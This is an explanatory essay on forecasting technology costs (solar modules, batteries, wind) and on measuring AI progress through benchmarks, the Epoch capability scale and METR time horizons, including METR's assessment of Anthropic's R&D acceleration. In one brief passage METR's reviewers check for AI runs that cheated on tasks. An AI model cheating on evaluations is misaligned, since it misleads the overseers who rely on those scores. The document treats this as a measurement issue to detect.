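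Technologies that improve faster also have more volatile costs. In Farmer and Lafond's data, volatility was on average about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, and this linear relationship explains 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. American milk has an improvement rate of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.02. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the figures are 0.45 and 0.38, and for DNA sequencing they are 0.84 and 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but they suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

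A forecaster can be confident that the cost of a fast-improving technology will fall and still be far wrong about its future level. If the forecaster knows the drift exactly and shocks are independent, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is about 7% for milk and a factor of 3.3 for DRAM. Even so, the expected fall in DRAM's cost is so large, about 90-fold, that a rise would be extremely unlikely.

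### Solar modules to 2030

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013 onward, when modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly price changes.

The expected change in the logarithm of the price over the 17 years from 2013 to 2030 is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7, which gives a median forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. With m = 33, τ = 17 and θ = 0.63, the corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 1.03. There is about a 5% chance that the price will be no lower in 2030 than in 2013, since it would have to end up 1.7 above the forecast on the logarithmic scale, or 1.65 standard deviations.

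This forecast is very wide, spanning about 2 cents to $1.18 within two standard deviations of the median. It is still good enough for some decisions. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose price had no trend. Solar would have an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024, however volatile the competitor's price was.

The same formula shows what a longer or shorter record would have done to the forecast for 2030, keeping the drift and volatility the same:

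| Yearly changes in the record | Standard deviation of log price | Typical error, as a factor | Chance of no fall by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.70 | 5.5 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.36 | 3.9 | 11% |
| 33 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 66 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 4% |
| Unlimited | 0.84 | 2.3 | 2% |

Extending the record from five years to 33 reduces the standard deviation by 39%, and extending it from 33 years to infinity reduces it by only another 19%. A short record therefore seriously limits long-range forecasts for a young technology, but for one with several decades of data, most of the remaining error comes from future shocks. The model treats these shocks as random, though someone who understood the causes of a silicon shortage might partly anticipate one.

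More frequent data would not help much. Monthly prices would give a better estimate of the volatility, but the estimated drift depends only on the first and last prices, so a forecaster can improve it only by finding older prices or waiting for new ones.

The table also assumes that the drift never changes. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching cargo into orbit, found that from about 2010, costs fell more with each doubling of the total payload sent into orbit than they had before. A forecaster who averaged the trend over the whole space age would have been slow to notice the change.

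### What modules have cost since

Solar module prices have fallen faster than their earlier trend of 10% a year. The global average price has dropped by 75% since 2017, according to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*. At 10% a year, that drop would have taken more than 13 years.

If prices had stayed flat from 2013 to 2017, a 75% fall after that would bring them to about 21 cents in 2013 dollars, already below the 2013 forecast's median of 25 cents for 2025. But prices also fell between 2013 and 2017. If they fell at the old trend rate, they would now be about 14 cents. The forecast gave roughly a one-in-four chance of a price that low in 2025, so the outcome is better than expected but not surprising. The 14 cents is only a rough estimate, and one technology cannot show whether the forecast's probabilities are well calibrated.

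PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports, using International Renewable Energy Agency figures, that module prices fell sharply between 2022 and 2025 and then stayed fairly stable into early 2026. China's solar industry association had announced plans to cut production.

An exact score for Farmer and Lafond's forecast would depend on the choice of price series. Their prices came from consulting firms. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources to cover 1975 to 2024, and from 2010 it relies on benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. Anyone who compares the forecast with this newer series is also measuring the difference between the two datasets.

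The forecaster's choice of what to count as the technology matters even more. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. Their trend gives about 3.5 cents for 2025, or about 2.3 cents for large installations, whose costs they put at about two-thirds of those for homes. IRENA's average for 2025 was 4.4 cents. Inflation explains part of the gap, and the result is well within their wide error range, but the cost of solar electricity seems to have fallen more slowly than forecast, while the cost of modules fell faster than forecast. Farmer and Lafond had warned of something like this, because the rest of a solar installation had not been getting cheaper as fast as the modules.

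### How far to trust the error bars

The hindcasts suggest that forecasters can predict the size of their own errors, which is more useful than a good point forecast. But the evidence has several weaknesses.

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped for lack of improvement include crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had been rising by about 13% a year. So the test measures the accuracy of trend forecasts for technologies that we already know will improve, which are a minority. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, observe that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. For example, the cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

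This selection should have tilted the sample towards good outcomes. Yet at long horizons progress was still slower than forecast, and it would presumably have fallen further short in an unselected sample. The problem is smaller for a technology with a record as long as solar's, because 33 years of falling prices are strong evidence that a technology belongs to the improving group, while five years are not.

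The selection may also exaggerate the link between improvement and volatility. A slow trend in a noisy record is not statistically significant, so the test for improvement removes technologies that improve slowly and are volatile. This helps explain why the remaining slow technologies are so steady, but it cannot explain why the fastest ones are so volatile.

Another weakness is the choice of θ. Farmer and Lafond picked 0.63 because it made the predicted errors as large as the actual ones, so the agreement in overall size is not an independent test. The agreement in how errors grow over 20 horizons is better evidence, since choosing a single number could not have guaranteed it. But when they estimated θ from each technology's own record, the average was only 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected because it made the predicted errors too small. The records may be too short to estimate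 θ accurately, or the higher value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as a drift that changes over time.

The choice of θ affects the solar forecast. With θ = 0.25, the standard deviation for 2030 falls from 1.03 to 0.91, and the chance that the price does not fall drops from 5% to 3%. With θ = 0, the figures are 0.76 and about 1%. Varying θ across its plausible range therefore changes the forecast about as much as having unlimited past data would. Farmer and Lafond later used 0.23 for solar modules in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, written with other colleagues.

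The evidence is thinnest at the longest horizons. A 20-year hindcast from five yearly changes needs a record of at least 26 years, and only nine of the 53 technologies have one. Those nine yield 121 forecasts at that horizon, 54 of them for American milk, which has by far the longest record. Milk also accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 hindcasts across all horizons. Farmer and Lafond checked that the overall pattern holds when every technology counts equally and when they remove a random half of the technologies, but nine technologies are too few to show much about how often a 20-year forecast goes badly wrong.

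Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and many of their records come from a book published in 1972. Those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the price of the raw materials for plastics and synthetic fibres, so hindcasts that use them don't cover one of the largest shocks in the chemical industry's history.

### Does it help to know how much industry will produce?

The main alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 23% per doubling. A forecaster who knew how fast factories would expand might expect Wright's law to be much more accurate than Moore's law, which predicts cost from time alone.

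Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Besides Moore's law and Wright's law, they tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a formula that uses only annual production, and two that combined several factors. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that uses only annual production did worse on short-range forecasts. One of the combined formulas, which used time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its hindcast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Each technology had only 10 to 39 years of data, so an extra parameter mostly helped the formula fit noise.

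The formulas differed little in forecast accuracy. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, but with random-walk versions of both laws. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even when given the actual future production, and mainly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts. This agrees with the result of Nagy and colleagues, but not with an earlier study that found Wright's law far superior.

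When Wright's law predicts too low a cost, Moore's law usually does too, and by a similar amount. Cumulative production generally grows at a steady percentage rate, so knowing it adds little to knowing the date. For solar modules, if production keeps growing at its past rate, Wright's law predicts a yearly change in log price of −0.1209 and Moore's law predicts −0.1213. A forecaster who averages the two therefore gains almost no accuracy, and their agreement is hardly extra evidence that they are right.

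### Trends against experts

People who need a cost forecast often ask experts instead of extrapolating past trends. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and two colleagues tested both approaches on energy technologies. They compared actual costs in 2019 with the ranges experts had predicted in surveys, and with forecasts from the same period made using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws.

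The models' ranges, meant to leave out only the lowest and highest 5% of possibilities, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the study. But both approaches were too pessimistic, with middle estimates above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

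The sample is small, with only six technologies from one sector over at most ten years. Since the same policies helped several of them, the six results may amount to only two or three independent ones. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models generally beat experts. The result on the width of the ranges may hold up better. In forecasts of ten technologies for 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

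Way and colleagues found a much larger gap in the economic models that inform climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that amounts to a fall of 80%, compared with 23% under the average projection. Extending the long-run trend of about 10% a year would have given a prediction of 65%.

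Many of these models use Wright's law, but the modellers also limited how fast solar power could spread and set minimums for its cost. Actual costs have since fallen below several of those minimums. The errors therefore came less from the trend than from these added assumptions. The modellers also call their results projections rather than forecasts.

Way and colleagues used Wright's law without such limits in their own hindcasts of solar, wind and battery costs, and most of the later costs fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the record was short and volatile. These hindcasts again used the actual amount of equipment installed, whereas the climate modellers had to estimate it. A forecast for 2020 published in 2010, also using Wright's law, provides a fairer comparison. According to Way and colleagues, it was far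 more accurate than any of the climate modellers' projections.

Later evidence from wind and batteries also shows that experts underestimated cost declines. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what a similar survey had predicted five years earlier. Extrapolating the long-term trend would have missed this change too. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that, with each doubling of experience, onshore wind had been improving two to four times as fast as its long-term record implied.

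*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks in which battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The study recommends Wright's law instead, because a 28% fall in price with each doubling of cumulative production fits the past data almost perfectly. That fit is weaker evidence than a good hindcast, because a formula can fit past data well and still predict poorly, as the overfitted one did in the contest of Nagy and colleagues.

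Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite a study of nuclear power in the United States, where cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Solar, wind and batteries did unusually well, so if researchers test forecasters only on those technologies, experts will seem to be always too pessimistic.

A new technology may not have a past cost trend to extrapolate. For such cases, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method that combines expert judgement with past cost trends. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much it has to be customised for each site, rather than estimating costs. The forecaster then looks up how quickly the costs of similar technologies have fallen. When its developers tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and plants that concentrate sunlight to make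 heat, the predicted cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. All three technologies already had long records, so the method has not yet been shown to work for the new technologies it was designed for.

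## Can technological progress, and AI progress in particular, be measured well enough to extrapolate?

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that the data measure the same thing throughout. This is true of electricity measured in kilowatt-hours but not of television sets, whose price trend mixes changes in cost with changes in what people were buying.

### Adjusting for quality

Economists usually correct for this with hedonic prices. They compare models on sale at the same time to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, and then follow the price of a fixed set of features over the years.

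Suppose a shop sells two computers this year, one for $800 and one that is twice as fast for $1,000. Buyers are paying 25% more for a doubling of speed. Next year the shop's best computer is twice as fast again and still costs $1,000. At this year's rates a machine that fast would have cost $1,250, so the hedonic price has fallen by 20%. An engineer who only wants calculations might divide the price by the speed instead, and would find that it has halved. If each rate continued for ten years, the forecasts would be very different:

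| What the forecaster tracks | Change in one year | What $1,000 becomes in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the best machine | none | $1,000 |
| Hedonic price | −20% | $107 |
| Price per calculation | −50% | $1 |

Each row measures something different. The last row suits a weather centre, which can use every calculation it can buy. The hedonic price is closer to what a household gains from a faster laptop.

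In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus measured computers by how fast they did standard work, and the prices he calculated fell markedly faster than those in official statistics. He also estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. The higher figure is 45 times the lower one, but spread evenly over a century, they amount to growth rates of 33% and 38% a year, a fairly small difference. A long record reduces the effect of a poor choice of unit on the estimated rate, but AI researchers have much shorter records.

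### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years of release. A benchmark also can't distinguish between models that are too weak to solve any of its tasks. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. Each benchmark therefore measures only a short stretch of progress.

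Scores can also rise because developers trained a model on internet text that included the benchmark's questions and answers. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this contamination across widely used benchmarks. They suggest keeping some questions secret and replacing others every month. This makes cheating harder, but a forecaster then has to show that the new questions are as difficult as the old ones.

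Even a clean, unsaturated benchmark only ranks models unless someone assumes a scale. Suppose the best score rises from 50% to 80% in one year and to 95% in the next. In percentage points, progress has slowed from 30 to 15. But the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 in the first year and 4 in the second, which looks like acceleration. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which statisticians often use, the gains are 1.39 and 1.56, or nearly steady. All three scales rank the models in the same order, so a forecaster cannot tell from the scores alone which scale to use for extrapolation.

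### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve the problem of short records by combining many benchmarks. They gave every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score of m on b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope controls how sharply the benchmark separates models. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 5, a model with capability 2.2 would score 73%, and one with capability 2.65, their estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, would score 96%.

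Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. If a group of models was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Researchers can then compare an early model tested only on the old benchmark with a recent model tested only on the new one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted those scores. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they fixed both using one benchmark, WinoGrande.

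On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula includes neither time nor computing power, so the steady rise did not come from an assumption about either.

#### How well the scale works

As a test, Ho and colleagues extended the trend forward from the start of September 2024 and compared the forecast with what happened over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date, just before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model.

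They also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulated data where the speed of progress doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise levels. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. On the real scores, it found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just under their threshold of two. With so many false alarms, this result alone would be a poor reason to believe that progress had sped up.

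The distances between models on the scale depend on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues used the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness. A different shape could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but widen some gaps and narrow others. A single number per model also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

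The measured trend also depends on the mix of benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think theirs is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. If researchers release many new reasoning tests just as developers begin to train reasoning models, the trend can steepen even if progress across all skills does not speed up.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Its task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

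1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues used:

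chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness. METR measures or estimates the difficulty of each task in advance, whereas Ho and colleagues had to infer it from the models' scores.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes, and the curve gives it a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

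A two-hour horizon describes a model's performance on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can grade the results. The horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or do everything a person can do in that time. The people whose completion times METR uses are new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than experienced staff. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

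Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects to the contrived tasks and to the small, biased sample of people. These are good reasons to distrust the hours as a measure of what AI can do in an office. A forecaster extending the trend is more narrowly concerned with whether the errors change over time.

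*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

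An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a possibility that cannot be tested with the public data. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than if the people who did the short tasks had attempted them, and METR would then underestimate how fast horizons grow.

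#### Running out of hard tasks

METR's measurements became much less certain in 2026, as models began to solve its hardest tasks. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to find the limit of its ability, and few were left. The estimates also became more sensitive to how the data were analysed. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

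This uncertainty about an existing model is at least as large as one forecaster's uncertainty about the best model almost a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the middle 60% of her forecast as about 15 to 40 hours, a factor of 2.7. If the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its middle 60% spans a factor of about 3.

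In a random-walk forecast, an error in the latest measurement affects both the starting point and the estimated growth rate. If the record contains seven yearly changes and the latest value is half the true one, a three-year forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.7.

METR released a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

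#### Benchmarks and office work

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the share of research tasks AI agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight.

Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's type of curve to these results gives a rough 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below METR's figure for Opus 4.6, but the horizon doubles every five months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are illustrations more than measurements, because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the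 data. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that benchmark extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He relies partly on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. The rough calculation supports his view at 80% success but contradicts it at 50%. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice between them has little effect on a forecast, though this may not be true for office work.

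### Costa's audit of the public record

To predict capability from computing power, a forecaster needs figures on both for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how often the public record provides both for a selection of 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. Of these, 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model.

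Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and a METR time horizon. Every open-weight system had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 26 closed systems with a horizon, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. The gaps are therefore largest for the newest leading models, which matter most to a forecast. Seven systems are also too few to separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms or data.

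Of the 71 quantitative results Costa collected, 52 (73%) came from one source, METR's time horizon programme. A fault in METR's tasks or methods would affect all 52, so they cannot confirm one another the way results from separate laboratories could.

#### When the ruler changes

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its measurements with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. Costa compared seven models measured on both versions by fitting a line to the logarithms of their horizons. The slope would be 1 if the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same amount, but he found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390.

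This slope means that one doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one. A trend that doubles every seven months on the old version would double every

7 ÷ 1.206 = 5.8 months

on the new one, without any change in the models. At seven months, a hundredfold increase takes almost four years. At 5.8 months it takes about eight months less. The ends of the confidence interval give doubling times of 5.0 and 6.9 months, so the change of version could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

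Costa also compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. An analyst using log-odds would therefore conclude that the new test kept the old scale, while one using percentage points would conclude that the new test stretched it.

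His comparisons are small. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 to 31 shared models. A larger comparison of METR's two versions than his seems possible, because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models that already had a horizon under the old version. His method also treats the old scores as exact, which tends to make the fitted slope too low.

The other figures also have limits. Costa worked alone and chose the 62 systems partly for their relevance to his planned analysis. The 73% describes only his collection, and someone who gathered more benchmark results from other sources would find a smaller share. The lack of compute estimates for recent closed models is harder to attribute to his selection, because developers have stopped disclosing the relevant information.

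### Evidence outsiders cannot see

AI companies have much better records than the public does, but outsiders rarely get to examine them. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers spent eleven weeks studying internal benchmark scores, training compute and staff numbers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and interviewing about 15 employees.

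They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

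That interval does not account for every choice in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

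Some of the acceleration in AI progress was not visible to outsiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models show a change of pace, whereas someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so outsiders who tracked only compute would have missed it.

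Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration could help others go faster and increase the risks. That may be a good reason to withhold the data, but it leaves outside forecasters unable to run hindcasts on it and with little means of testing METR's conclusion.

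Private access to evidence reduces the measurement problem but doesn't remove it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

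### Are imperfect measures good enough?

Forecasters have managed with imperfect measurements before. Price series for solar modules disagree with one another, yet the errors in trend forecasts of technology costs have been roughly as large as expected. Measures of AI progress are also fairly consistent with one another. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The scores explained 85% of the variation. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year means that horizons double about every four months, although they give five months in their main text.

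This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if they measure different things. Ho and colleagues chose the models for their check at random, so the check did not test whether earlier models could be used to predict later ones. Both measures are also weighted towards tasks with clear right answers, so they could agree while missing the same skills.

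A better test would be to publish a forecast with probabilities, fix the version of the measure in advance, and score the result later with a proper scoring rule. The forecast by Ho and colleagues shows why the version matters. Their trend extends to a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, but Epoch AI, where several of them work, now continues the scale as an index with different units and new data. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2028 will have to convert the index back to the 2025 scale, and the score will depend partly on that conversion.

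Costa recommends rerunning a fixed group of open-weight models on every new version of a benchmark. These models' abilities stay the same, so any change in their scores would come from the benchmark or how testers ran it. Closed models are less useful for this because developers withdraw them, which is one reason METR could not re-estimate all of its older results.

Researchers could also check whether the measures predict something with a more stable unit. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on the same hardware as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 improvements. METR has used the contest to compare the costs of human and AI research. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and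 calculated the budget up to which an AI system is cheaper than people for the same improvement. For six models, that budget ranged from nothing to $3,300. A minute on fixed hardware is as stable a unit as a kilowatt-hour, but the estimate of human costs relies largely on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and the contest covers only one narrow kind of AI research.

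## Would a better theory of progress give better forecasts?

Someone with a perfect record of past costs could still be wrong about why they fell. Often this error doesn't affect the forecast, because rival explanations lead to the same forecast as long as an industry carries on as before. The explanation matters when investment changes or engineers reach a physical limit.

### Two laws that fit the same data

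Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost and x the logarithm of its cumulative production. Under Wright's law, y is a straight line in x. If cumulative production grows exponentially, x is a straight line in time:

y = y₀ + ωx and x = x₀ + rt

so y = (y₀ + ωx₀) + ωrt

The last line is Moore's law with a drift of μ = ωr, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. This is why the two laws gave almost identical forecasts for solar modules. For these modules, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* puts ω at −0.38 and r at 0.318.

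Cumulative production grows more steadily than annual production because each year adds only a small amount to a large total. For magnesium in the same dataset, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.63 for annual production and 0.21 for cumulative production. Cost records therefore rarely contain growth uneven enough for a statistician to tell the two laws apart.

They give very different forecasts once production changes pace. The table shows the price of a solar module ten years from now, as a share of today's price:

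| Growth of cumulative production | Moore's law | Wright's law | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the past rate | 30% | 55% | 40% |
| Past rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Twice the past rate | 30% | 9% | 16% |

A company that expects business as usual can use any column, but a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels has to choose one. The choice depends on whether experience lowers costs or low prices lead people to buy more, and Wright's law fits past data in either case.

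Wartime factories are a better test, because armies ordered weapons based more on military need than on price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected American data from the Second World War, including unit costs for more than 500 military products. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling as the total built rose. Across all their data, Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time, a stand-in for all other factors, such as knowledge from other industries.

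The last column of the table applies that even split to solar modules, which is only a guess. The effect of experience varied widely between wartime products, so the average is a poor guide to any one technology.

### Why might cost fall with experience?

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, proposed a mechanism for Wright's law. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost, and assume that a change to one component forces changes to some of the others. A new engine may need a new gearbox, for example. Engineers improve the design by trial and error:

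1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components that depend on it. Together with the one picked, they form a cluster of d components.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each component in the cluster.
4. Keep the changes if the total cost of the cluster falls. Otherwise, return to the old design.

Suppose each attempt to improve a single component produces a version whose cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of beating the present cost c is c, and a success halves the cost on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c²/2. As the component gets cheaper, successes become rarer and save less on average. After many attempts, the cost is inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

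In a larger cluster, several new costs have to come out low together, which makes success less likely. The cost then falls as

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and equals 1 in the example above. With γ = 1, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 50% if each change affects one component, by 29% if it affects two and by 21% if it affects three. Falls of about 20% per doubling of production are common in real cost records. The number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate, so a large design can improve quickly if its parts are independent.

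In real designs, some components are harder to improve than others, and the hardest one eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. Progress comes in rare, large steps if one such component dominates the cost, but it is steadier if several are equally hard to improve, because their fluctuations average out. Forecasters can therefore also use the model to predict volatility, which they need for their error bars.

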